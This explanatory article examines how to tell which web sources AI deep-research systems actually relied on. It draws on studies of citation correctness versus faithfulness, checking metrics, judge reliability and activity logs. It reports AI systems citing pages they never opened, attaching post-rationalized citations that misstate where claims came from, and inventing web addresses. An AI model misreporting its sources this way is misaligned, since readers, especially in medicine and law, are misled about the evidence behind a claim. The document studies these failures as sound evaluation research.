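# Checking which sources an AI deep-research report relied on

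## How a deep-research report is made, and what it means to rely on a source

A deep-research system is an AI system that takes a question, plans how to answer it, searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched a deep-research system in February 2025. Anthropic has one for Claude, Google has one for Gemini, and there are also open-source systems. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), that a report takes 5 to 30 minutes, and presented the citations as the way for users to verify it.

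A citation gives the reader a place to check a sentence. A reader may also want to know which pages the report relied on, meaning the pages that changed how it turned out. These overlap with the cited pages, but the way these systems work doesn't guarantee that the two sets are the same.

### One run, from question to report

Suppose a user asks whether a four-day working week lowers productivity. The system first draws up a plan that breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which trials have taken place, how they measured output, and who paid for them. In ChatGPT, the user can edit this plan before the research begins and can limit the search to chosen websites, according to OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The plan affects which sources the system finds, since a plan built around trials will lead to different pages from one built around economic theory.

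Several agents may then share the work. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, in a loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent (called the orchestrator in other systems) that writes the plan and saves it outside its working text, because the beginning of that text may be lost if it grows too long. The lead agent also creates subagents and gives each one part of the question.

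A subagent writes search queries, and a search engine returns a list of web addresses, usually with short extracts (snippets). *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots. In these ordinary chats, when ChatGPT searched the web, it collected about 43 addresses per prompt on average, over roughly three queries, while Claude collected about 17. OpenAI says its deep-research mode can draw on hundreds of sources.

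Opening a page is a separate step from searching, and the agent may skip it. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three kinds of action in the log: searching, opening a page, and looking for text within a page. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training such systems, also separates these actions in its agent instructions. A search tool returns numbered snippets, a browsing tool opens pages that an earlier search has found, and the agent cites by snippet number. An agent with those instructions can cite a page after seeing a few lines of it.

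The subagents condense what they find into notes for the lead agent, which may never see the pages themselves. The lead agent reviews the notes, may order more research, and writes a draft. In the leading open-source systems, the chain is longer. One agent shortens the retrieved pages, another turns the shortened text into notes with citations, and the orchestrator assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to a game of telephone.

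Anthropic's system adds citations last. When the research is finished, it passes the findings to a separate CitationAgent, which goes through the documents and the report to determine where citations belong. Other systems have the model write citations along with the text. The user receives the report, and in ChatGPT also a list of sources used and a history of the system's activity. The full record of a run, called its trace, contains much more: plans, queries, pages opened, notes, drafts and any reasoning that the model wrote down.

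### Retrieved text and model memory

Deep research grew out of a simpler technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) introduced it. The system finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer with the passages in view. The paper distinguishes two stores of knowledge. One is the searchable collection of documents, which people can inspect and replace as the world changes. The other is what the model learned in training, stored in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers call this second store parametric memory; a plainer name is model memory. A model can state a fact from memory without reading any page.

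In its basic form, retrieval-augmented generation follows a fixed workflow, fetching passages once and then answering. A deep-research system searches repeatedly, choosing each step based on what it has read so far. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), a survey of the field, describes four components that the system cycles through: query planning, information acquisition, memory management (managing the system's running notes) and answer generation.

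Tracing a report to its sources is harder because a model that searches the web can still draw on its memory. In MS-Agent, one of the open-source systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, the orchestrator writes its plan before any web search, so the first outline can only come from the user's question and the model's memory. Memory probably supplies finished claims too. Amani and colleagues broke chatbot answers into single claims and compared each with the pages that the search had returned. They found no supporting page for at least 15 to 20% of the claims. These claims were less accurate on average than supported ones, and they may have come from memory, though the researchers could not observe this directly.

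A page can also influence the research without contributing any words to the report. In the four-day-week example, a blog post might mention a trial in Iceland, leading the agent to search for the trial, find the official evaluation and cite that instead. A reader of the report would never learn of the blog post. Amani and colleagues found evidence of this kind of influence when they traced the new words in successive queries. Later queries drew increasingly on earlier search results.

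### Five things that can be true of a page

Five terms describe different ways a page can relate to a report. A system has *retrieved* a page if a search returned it, and *opened* the page if it then fetched the page's text. It has *cited* the page if the report links to it. The page *supports* a claim if a reader would find the claim borne out there, and a citation is correct if the cited page supports the claim. The system *relied on* the page if the page had a causal influence, meaning that the claim or the course of the research would have been different without it.

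An AI research system can cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often systems opened the pages they cited, over four sets of research questions. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 9 to 19% of its cited links and GPT Sol 5.6 opened 16 to 30%. Claude Sonnet 5 opened about 1 to 3.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 opened 0.2 to 2.3%. A model that never opens a page may still have seen part of it in the search results. For Luna that part was short, with a median of 585 characters. Claude's search results arrive encrypted, so outsiders cannot tell how much text the model received. Even when a system opens a page, the model writing the report may not see all of it. The open-source system QUEST opened 74% of its cited links on one set of questions, but a second model read the pages and passed back only an extract.

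Citing a page does not ensure that it supports the claim either. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) evaluated 14 models and found that the links worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy, the agreement between claim and page, was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. A report can even cite a page that was never retrieved. In the study by Amani and colleagues, up to about 5% of cited addresses had not come from the search results.

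ChatGPT cited about 13% of the web addresses its searches returned, and Grok, xAI's chatbot, cited under 2%. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Amani and colleagues interpret this as reliance on uncited sources, which seems likely for many of the claims. But their test measures only whether a page supports a claim, so it would also count a fact the model took from memory if an uncited page happened to contain it.

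The table applies the five states to the invented report on the four-day week.

| Page | Retrieved | Opened | Cited | Supports the claim | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official evaluation, which the agent read and summarised | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ministry web page, which a later step attached to a finished sentence | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Blog post that led the agent to the Icelandic trial | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
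| News story whose snippet supplied a figure | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| University page that shares a few keywords with the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The report cites the ministry page instead of the news story the AI actually used. A reader with only the report could detect the fault in the last row by following the link, but the ministry page would pass that check.

### When a citation is faithful

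Researchers had noticed this gap before deep-research products existed. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two fields were using "attribution" for different things. A corroborative attribution names a source that supports the output, while a contributive attribution names one that influenced it, which in the work they surveyed was usually a document from the model's training data.

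Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, carried the distinction over to citations of retrieved documents ("RAG" abbreviates retrieval-augmented generation). Write *s* for a statement in the answer, *A* for the set of documents that the system retrieved, and *a* for the document that the answer cites. The citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

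1. *a* belongs to *A*;
2. *a* supports *s*;
3. *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

The second condition is correctness, and most earlier evaluations checked nothing beyond it. A citation must be correct to be faithful, but correctness alone is not enough.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The system retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin", and its citation can come about in three ways.

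In the first case the model takes the answer from document 1 and cites document 1. The citation is correct and faithful.

In the second, the model produces the answer from memory, then cites document 1 because it agrees with the answer. The citation is still correct, but Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, which means producing the claim first and then attaching a citation that seems to fit.

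In the third case, the model again answers from memory, but it cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there. The citation is post-rationalized and wrong.

A reader who follows the link will catch the third case but can't tell the first two apart, because both produce the same text with the same citation. Wallat and colleagues conjecture that judging faithfulness requires examining both the citation and the process that produced it. They also planted text in retrieved passages to show that post-rationalization happens in practice. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, later repeated the experiment with better controls and a smaller model, and estimated the rate at roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

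When a separate step adds citations after the text is written, Wallat and colleagues call them "unfaithful to the model by design". That seems right for a system that writes an answer from memory and only then looks for documents, since a document found after the sentence was written cannot have caused it. It goes a little too far for a system like Anthropic's, where the CitationAgent works on documents from research already done and may well pick the page that the sentence came from. Such a citation would be faithful by the three conditions. But the agent would have picked a matching page even if the sentence had come from somewhere else, so the match is weak evidence of where the sentence came from.

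The third condition is also harder to apply than it looks, because two retrieved pages may contain the same figure. If one is removed, the system can get the figure from the other, and the sentence doesn't change. Wallat and colleagues allow for this. They write that if someone alters the relevant information in a faithfully cited document, either the statement should change or the process behind it should, for instance by turning to different evidence or to memory. An unchanged sentence therefore doesn't prove that the removed page played no part the first time.

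Reliance is broader than faithfulness in one respect. Faithfulness is a property of citations, so it doesn't apply to pages the report doesn't cite, such as the blog post in the table, but reliance does.

### Why the difference matters

When a claim is a single fact that a reader can check in a minute, correctness is arguably all the reader needs. For example, nobody minds if a historian remembers a date and looks up a reference for it afterwards.

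A citation is weaker evidence of reliance for the conclusions of a long report, which usually rest on many pages at once. Suppose the official evaluation of the Icelandic trial is cited for a conclusion, and its publisher later retracts it because of a serious error. The conclusion should be dropped if it depended on the evaluation, but it may survive if the system reached it from other evidence and cited the evaluation only for show. The citation looks the same in both cases, so a reader who goes by citations alone risks rejecting a sound finding or keeping a bad one. Uncited pages are a worse problem, because when one is retracted the reader has no reason to connect it to the report. If several pages carry the same finding, it also matters whether they reached it independently or copied it from the retracted page.

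Bias raises the same problem. People testing Anthropic's early agents noticed that they consistently chose content farms, sites that publish text designed to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped. But a system with this bias could draw its conclusions from a content farm and cite a respectable page that supports them, and a check of the citations would not reveal this. Singha Roy and colleagues point to work by Zhu and colleagues in which even a single misleading document led to false conclusions in final reports.

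Wallat and colleagues observe that in law and medicine even checking whether a citation is correct can be difficult, because the documents are complex and judging whether they support a sentence takes expertise. Readers in those fields are likely to treat the citation as a sign of how the answer came about. They would then trust a post-rationalized citation for this reason, even though it doesn't show how the answer was produced.

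Several kinds of evidence bear on what a report relied on, and they differ in the access they require:

- With the report alone, anyone can compare a claim with the page it cites. This tests support and leaves the cause open.
- A visible log, such as the activity history in ChatGPT, can add which pages the system searched for and opened. Not every product has one; Google's Deep Research interface for developers returns only the report and its links.
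- With the full trace, an investigator can follow a claim or a mistake back through drafts and notes to the step where it entered. Developers have this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-source system.
- The ability to rerun a system makes experiments possible: change, plant or remove a source and see what happens to the report. Agents take different paths even on identical prompts, so one rerun proves little.
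- Access to the model's weights, another name for its parameters, lets researchers examine the computation that produced a citation.
- A large collection of answers from the same system can reveal a steady preference for certain sources, although it cannot settle where any one sentence came from.

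## Comparing the finished report with the pages it cites

The simplest way to check a deep-research report is to follow a claim's citation and decide whether the cited page supports the claim. This requires only the report and access to the web. It is easy to do by hand for a few claims, but a long report can contain more than a hundred, so researchers have automated the check, usually with a language model as the judge.

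### The check, step by step

Suppose the report on the four-day week contains this passage, with a single link at the end: "The trial covered 40 workplaces and ran for six months. Output held steady in most of them."

The first step is to split the text into claims. The opening sentence contains two, the number of workplaces and the length of the trial, and a page could confirm one without the other. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split the text. The model also sets aside statements that don't help to answer the question, such as introductory remarks.

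Next the checker decides which claims need a citation and which citations belong to each claim. The judge instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* require a citation for a concrete fact, a number or a comparison, but not for a transition or a summary of claims that already have citations. Matching links to claims is less clear, since the link in the passage above might cover both sentences or only the second. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller et al.) always applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it.

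The checker then fetches each cited page and extracts its text. Three questions remain, each harder than the one before:

1. Does the link lead to a readable page?
2. Is the page about the subject of the claim?
3. Does the page support the claim?

Answering the third question requires an entailment test, a judgement of whether one text supports another. A general article about four-day weeks that never mentions sick leave should fail this test for the claim that sick leave fell by a third, even though it would pass the relevance test.

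*Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training deep-research systems, instructs a judge to break a claim into its factual parts, keeping every name, number, date and qualifier, and to look for direct support for each part. A paraphrase counts as support, but a shared topic or a plausible inference does not. When a claim cites several pages, the judge tests each page alone and then all of them together. For example, the sentence "output held steady in Iceland and rose in Japan" might cite one page on Iceland and another on Japan, which support the whole sentence only when taken together.

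### Two matrices and the scores they give

DeepTRACE organises the results in two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source the report lists. In the citation matrix, *C*, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In the factual-support matrix, *F*, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Filling in *F* means comparing every statement with every listed source, and the DeepTRACE audit needed roughly 80,000 such judgements.

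The table below combines the two matrices for an invented report with four claims and three sources. All four claims need a citation.

| Claim | Official evaluation | News story | Ministry page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial covered 40 workplaces | cited, supports | cited, supports | – |
| 2. Output held steady in most of them | cited, supports | supports | cited |
| 3. Sick leave fell by a third | – | supports | cited |
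| 4. The government paid for the trial | supports | – | supports |

**Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. The report makes five citations. Three of them are sound, and the two to the ministry page are not:

precision = Σ(*C* × *F*) / Σ*C* = 3/5 = 60%

Here *C* × *F* multiplies the matrices cell by cell, so a cell is 1 only where a source is both cited and supportive, and Σ adds up all the cells.

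**Citation recall** is the share of claims needing a citation that their cited sources support. Claims 1 and 2 pass. Claim 3 fails because it cites the wrong page, and claim 4 fails because it cites nothing:

recall = 2/4 = 50%

Anyone comparing systems needs both scores, because a system can improve either one without doing better research. If it deleted the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%. If it cited all three pages for every claim, recall would rise to 100% and precision would stay almost the same, at 58% (7/12).

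DeepTRACE calls precision "citation accuracy". Its other citation score, "citation thoroughness", resembles recall but has a different denominator. It divides the number of sound citations by the number of cells where a source supports a claim, which here gives 3/7, or 43%. The report loses marks for not citing the news story under claim 2, even though that claim already has a good citation. DeepTRACE counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it. By that measure the invented report has no unsupported statements, although a reader who followed the links would fail to confirm half of its claims.

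Definitions also vary between papers. DEEPRUBRIC's precision test passes a citation if the extract supports *some* key points of the statement, which is much more lenient than Dr.Credit's test. The same report could get very different scores on the two tests.

### Results for deep-research systems

The DeepTRACE audit tested public AI search products on 303 questions. Of these, 168 were debate questions and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results for the deep-research modes date from 27 August 2025.

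| System | Sources listed per report | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |

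(The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, so one of the two figures must be a mistake.)

A long list of sources did not guarantee that statements were supported. YouChat listed the most sources, but it left two thirds of them uncited and had no supporting source for three quarters of its relevant statements.

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of those citations were sound, each report should have had about three supported statements. Yet the unsupported rate implies that almost none of the relevant statements had support. Both can be true if nearly all the sound citations belonged to statements the judge set aside as irrelevant, or if individual reports differed greatly from the averages. The extreme rates in the last column therefore deserve some caution.

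Cited but Not Verified compared 14 models by giving each the same kind of web-search agent and 130 research questions. It scored their citations on the three questions above: whether the link works, whether the content is relevant, and whether the facts check out.

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
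| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who only clicks links and glances at the pages would find little wrong with most of these models' citations. But the fact check fails a citation if the page contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. A failure therefore doesn't mean that the claim is false.

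The researchers also tested whether more searching helps. They capped the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) at seven levels between 2 and 150. As the cap rose, the fact-check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only two models in this experiment. The average drop was about 42 percentage points, which roughly halved the mean score. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant throughout.

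Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model working with many sources mixes up which fact came from which source. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A model that searches more may also write more specific sentences, or put more sentences in front of each link, and either would lower the score under their rules. The two models also differ too much to predict the size of the effect for any other system.

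More recent systems still differ widely. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored reports from nine systems on 40 research tasks. Its evidence score, out of 100, combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research running GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 69.6, Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46.1, and Qwen Deep Research scored 39.6. LongCat-DeepResearch came second with 83.6, though several people worked on both it and the benchmark. These scores are not percentages of correct citations, because the judge looks up only the claims that seem important to the assessment, and part of the score depends on comparison with the other systems' reports.

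### Addresses that lead nowhere

The check can fail at the first step because the cited page may not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens in two collections of answers. The first came from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions for which other researchers had already gathered reports. Rao et al. analysed the reports from two deep-research systems and eight models with ordinary web search. The paper gives a total of 53,090 web addresses, which seems to cover all 23 systems in the collection, since the rows for these ten add up to 23,269. For the second collection, Rao et al. put questions from ExpertQA, written by specialists in 32 fields, to three search-equipped models and collected 168,021 addresses.

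Their program requested each address. It counted an address as non-resolving if the server returned an error or the connection failed, except for error 403 ("forbidden"), which usually means a live site is blocking automated visitors. It then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers called an address stale if the archive held a copy, since the page had once existed. If the archive had no copy from any date, they called the address hallucinated, meaning it probably never existed.

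| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Of all addresses, probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary search (range) | 7,839 in total | 5.4–8.8% | 3.0–8.8% |

On the ExpertQA questions, 4.2% of addresses from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to resolve, compared with 8.5% from GPT-5.1 and 9.4% from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

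Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research systems invent web addresses more often than ordinary search models do (10.7% against 4.8%). That conclusion depends almost entirely on Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research addresses. OpenAI's system invented addresses less often than the average for ordinary search models.

They also describe their estimates of invented addresses as conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive doesn't hold every page. A real page that went offline before it was archived counts as invented. Amani and colleagues used a similar archive test on ordinary chats, and their results suggest that such mislabelling happens. In the ChatGPT logs, the test labelled as hallucinated 2.0% of the cited addresses that the search engine had returned, compared with 1.0% of those that the model had apparently supplied from memory.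 A search engine is unlikely to return a page that never existed, so many of the labels in the first group are probably wrong. Temporary failures also make the checks less reliable. When Rao and colleagues revisited a sample of unclassifiable addresses with a real browser, about half of those that had failed to connect turned out to be live or merely blocked.

The problem looks smaller for newer chat assistants. Amani and colleagues replayed 1,000 user prompts and labelled as hallucinated 0.2% of the search results GPT-5.3 cited, 1.8% of those Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited and 0.1% of those Grok 4.3 cited. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Rao and colleagues, because the runs were not deep research and Amani and colleagues considered only addresses whose server explicitly reported the page missing.

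Rao and colleagues propose letting the model test its own links. Their tool, urlhealth, labels each address as live, dead, probably hallucinated or unknown, and the model can replace bad addresses before it finishes. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

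This helps a reader who wants a working link, but it may make the report's real sources harder to identify, because a page swapped in after the sentence was written is not where the sentence came from.

### How reliable is the judge?

All the support scores above depend on a model's judgement. To test how much the choice of judge matters, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave the same cited answers to five automatic judges. The most lenient found about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest found up to about 18%.

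Much of that gap came from strict judges rejecting good citations. On 208 claim-and-passage pairs that people had labelled, the strictest judge accepted only 25% of the supported claims but rejected 97% of the unsupported ones. The most lenient accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones. A low support score can therefore result from poor citations or an overly strict judge, and scores from two papers that used different judges are not comparable.

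The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad, though they largely agreed about the good ones. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, one judge approved 60 to 80% of the citations that another had flagged. High agreement on good citations can make a judge look better than it is, because most citations in such samples are good. If 95 citations out of 100 are sound, a judge that approves everything will agree with a careful human 95% of the time, even though it finds no errors.

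In published tests, automatic judges have agreed with people to varying degrees. Amani and colleagues report 93% agreement between their judge and human annotators, but on only 30 examples. The DeepTRACE judge had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate. In CompareDR, the automatic evaluator agreed with people about which of two reports had better evidence in 59% of cases, with ties allowed, its lowest agreement on any of the five qualities it assessed. The judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, did better, agreeing closely with an expert's labels (a kappa of 0.82, which corrects for chance agreement). It used narrow definitions for one type of document, which probably helped.

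Judges can be too strict or too lenient, depending partly on the kind of text. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, includes claims taken directly from a paper, so the correct label is always "supported". In 55% of 150 errors on these claims, the judge found the right passage but marked the claim down over one detail, such as an exact count that the passage didn't repeat. Legal citations can make judges too lenient, since two cases can share facts and vocabulary while only one supports the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) instructed models to check for support on the exact page cited. With this instruction, they caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the hardest errors in court opinions, where only the page number was wrong, but they also raised more false alarms.

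Goo and colleagues suggest a way to work with an imperfect judge. The judge scores each citation for how likely it is to be supported. The user collects citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts them by score and sets a threshold. With 99 labelled examples and a target of catching 90% of bad citations, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Flagging everything at or below it catches a new bad citation with at least 90% probability, if the new cases resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set to catch 90% of easy cases caught only 37% of harder ones, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. Misattributed citations in a real report are likely to be the harder kind.

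### Pages the checker cannot read, and pages that have changed

The judge also needs the text of the cited page. In the DeepTRACE audit, about 15% of URLs returned an error when the program tried to extract the page, because it was paywalled or gone. The researchers excluded these sources from the support calculations, whereas Cited but Not Verified counts a paywalled page as a broken link. The same paywalled article could therefore be left out of one study's scores and count against the system in the other's.

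Both treatments bias the result, because the blocked pages are not a random sample. In the ExpertQA answers that Rao and colleagues collected, between 7% and 17% of addresses returned the "forbidden" error, depending on the model. Most of these addresses belonged to academic publishers, so a system that cites journals is harder to check than one that cites open blogs.

A program can miss a failed retrieval because a web server may send 200, the code for success, with a login wall, an advertisement for an expired domain or an empty page. If the program relies on the code, it will pass this text to the judge, which will correctly report that the text doesn't support the claim. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) measured the effect on sources cited in ExpertQA's original answers. Based on the code alone, 274 citations appeared to have drifted, meaning that the page was live but no longer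 supported the claim. In 217 of these cases (79%), the program had never obtained a usable page. The codes also marked only 11.8% of addresses as dead, while 16.0% no longer served the cited content.

Pages can change after a report cites them. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes a 2016 study by Jones and colleagues, who found that over 75% of web references in scholarly work pointed to content that had since changed. Many of these changes won't affect the cited fact. But a checker who visits a page months later can't tell whether the citation was wrong from the start or the page has changed, unless someone kept a copy.

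Goo and colleagues warn that giving the judge only the opening part of a passage inflates the rate of unsupported citations severalfold, because the support may come further down. The relevance judge in Cited but Not Verified was given 5,000 characters of each page, so it may have marked some relevant pages as irrelevant.

### Claims that spread over several sentences

The scores also depend on the rule for matching links to sentences. In the earlier passage, one link follows two sentences, the first of which gives the length of the trial. If the link covers both sentences and the cited evaluation doesn't give that length, the first sentence has a failed citation, which lowers precision. If the link covers only the second sentence, the first has no citation, which lowers recall instead.

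AI systems, like human writers, place citations loosely. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30 to 46% of cases. A substantial share of the remaining claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the same answer. A rule that accepts only the adjacent citation treats those cases as errors, though a patient reader could still confirm the claims.

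Conclusions are even harder to check. A report might draw on six evaluations to conclude that shorter working weeks suit office work better than hospitals, and no single page may contain that conclusion. A judge that follows the Dr.Credit instructions will reject such an inference even if it is plausible, while a more lenient judge may accept any page on the topic as support. The test works best for isolated facts and worst for conclusions, which readers of a long report are most likely to act on.

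### From support to reliance

A failed check gives some information about where a claim came from. If the cited page never contained a figure, the system cannot have copied the figure from it. But the system might have misread the page, turning 12% into 21%, in which case the page influenced a claim it doesn't support. Distinguishing a misreading from a figure that came from elsewhere requires a record of the run, which is why Hirsch and colleagues test each agent's output separately to locate the error.

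A passed check is weaker evidence of where the claims came from, even if the judge makes no mistakes and the copy of every page is perfect. Suppose the system repairs the invented report in the table. It drops the two bad citations to the ministry page, cites the news story for sick leave, and cites the ministry page for the funding. Every claim now has a citation and every citation supports its claim, so precision and recall are both 100%.

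Those citations could still be the correct but unfaithful kind that Wallat and colleagues describe. Both matrices, and any score calculated from them, would be the same either way. A perfect score shows that the cited pages could support the claims, but not whether the system used them.

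## What activity logs and written reasoning reveal about the sources used

A log of the run narrows down where a claim could have come from. If the log lists every page that the system found and opened, a page missing from it supplied nothing during that run, although the same text may have been in the model's training data. A listed page was available to the system, but its listing doesn't prove that the report relied on it.

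Logs usually contain two kinds of entry. Some record actions, such as searching for "Iceland shorter working week evaluation" or opening a page. The software that carries out the action writes these entries, so they are good evidence that the action happened. Other entries contain reasoning that the model writes before it acts or answers (researchers call this a chain of thought). In the four-day-week example, the model might write that the ministry's figures look more reliable than a newspaper's. That may be why it chose the ministry page, but the model can also write a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice.

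### What users and developers can see

ChatGPT users get a deep-research run's source list and activity history. They can also watch the run as it happens and interrupt it to change which sources it may use. Companies with enterprise accounts can retrieve a record of the activity through a compliance interface, according to OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to its search tool, describes a "sources" field that developers can request along with the log of searches and page openings. According to the guide, this list is often longer than the list of citations, which covers only the most relevant references. The guide describes the field both as the addresses "retrieved" in a search and as those the model "consulted". These could be very different lists, since some models rarely open even the pages they cite. Unless the log shows that the model opened a listed page, it is safer to assume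 only that the page was retrieved.

Some influences on source choice come before the first search. According to OpenAI's deep-research guide for developers, ChatGPT uses an intermediate model to ask clarifying questions and then rewrite the user's request in more detail. The guide includes sample rewriting instructions for developers who want to add this step themselves. These instructions favour official websites over aggregators for product research, and original papers over surveys for academic questions. A developer who used them would get reports that lean towards official sites because of the rewritten prompt, which a log of searches alone would not show.

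Google's help page for the Gemini app, *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, describes an editable plan, a choice of sources and a finished report, but doesn't mention an activity history or a list of pages visited. The app may show more than the page describes. Developers can review the plan and turn on summaries of the agent's thinking, according to Google's documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*.

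Anthropic's help page *Use research on Claude* describes a series of searches that build on each other and end in an answer with citations. Anthropic notes elsewhere that turning on Research also turns on extended thinking by default. The model therefore normally writes reasoning during these runs. For Grok, xAI separates in-text citations from sources encountered during the search. A developer who switches off in-text citations may still receive a list of encountered sources, but nothing then connects a source to a particular sentence.

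A user's browser can receive more detailed data than the screen displays. In *How ChatGPT Deep Research reads your site*, Konitzny describes recordings of this data from June 2026, covering more than ten accounts with about 20 requests each. The recordings contained search queries, result lists, the text returned from opened pages, and narrated reasoning. When the agent followed a link, the entry also named the page where it found the link. If the agent reached the Icelandic evaluation through a link in the blog post, the entry would therefore name that post. The recordings also showed failed attempts that the final reports didn't mention, such as attempts to open pages that blocked the crawler.

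Konitzny works for Peec AI, a marketing company that sells tools for tracking how AI systems use websites. He reports that ChatGPT reads far more pages than it cites, but he gives no figure, and his employer sells a way to measure that gap. His account is useful mainly as a guide to what such logs contain. Researchers have also reconstructed traces from web interfaces to locate errors.

### The displayed reasoning is a summary

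OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the full reasoning of their current models and offer a summary instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that developers can opt in to a summary but cannot get the raw text. They can see how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the reasoning took up. In one sample response, it took up 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced. Another OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

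Anthropic tells developers that the thinking text they see is "never the raw chain of thought", and many of its models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. Google also outputs only a summary of Gemini's thoughts. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, every thought step comes with an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning, but the readable summary may be empty.

A source can also drop out of the record when the model's raw reasoning is summarized. Suppose the raw reasoning contained the thought "This blog post mentions a trial in Iceland, so I should find the official evaluation." The summary might read "Looking for an official evaluation of the Icelandic trial." A reader of the summary can't tell whether the blog post was missing from the raw reasoning or was left out of the summary. A source's absence from a summary is therefore very weak evidence that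 it had no influence.

The reasoning text in Konitzny's recordings was probably a summary, given OpenAI's documentation, although he calls it ChatGPT's "private chain of thought". Researchers who want the full reasoning have to use open models or the few commercial ones that have displayed it.

### How many visited pages go uncited

Anyone with a log of the pages a model visited can count the ones its answer doesn't cite. Strauss, Yang and colleagues did this in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) for 13,929 answers from models with web search. The answers came from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. They covered about 7,000 questions from March and April 2025, with 11 models in total. These were ordinary search answers, much shorter than deep-research reports.

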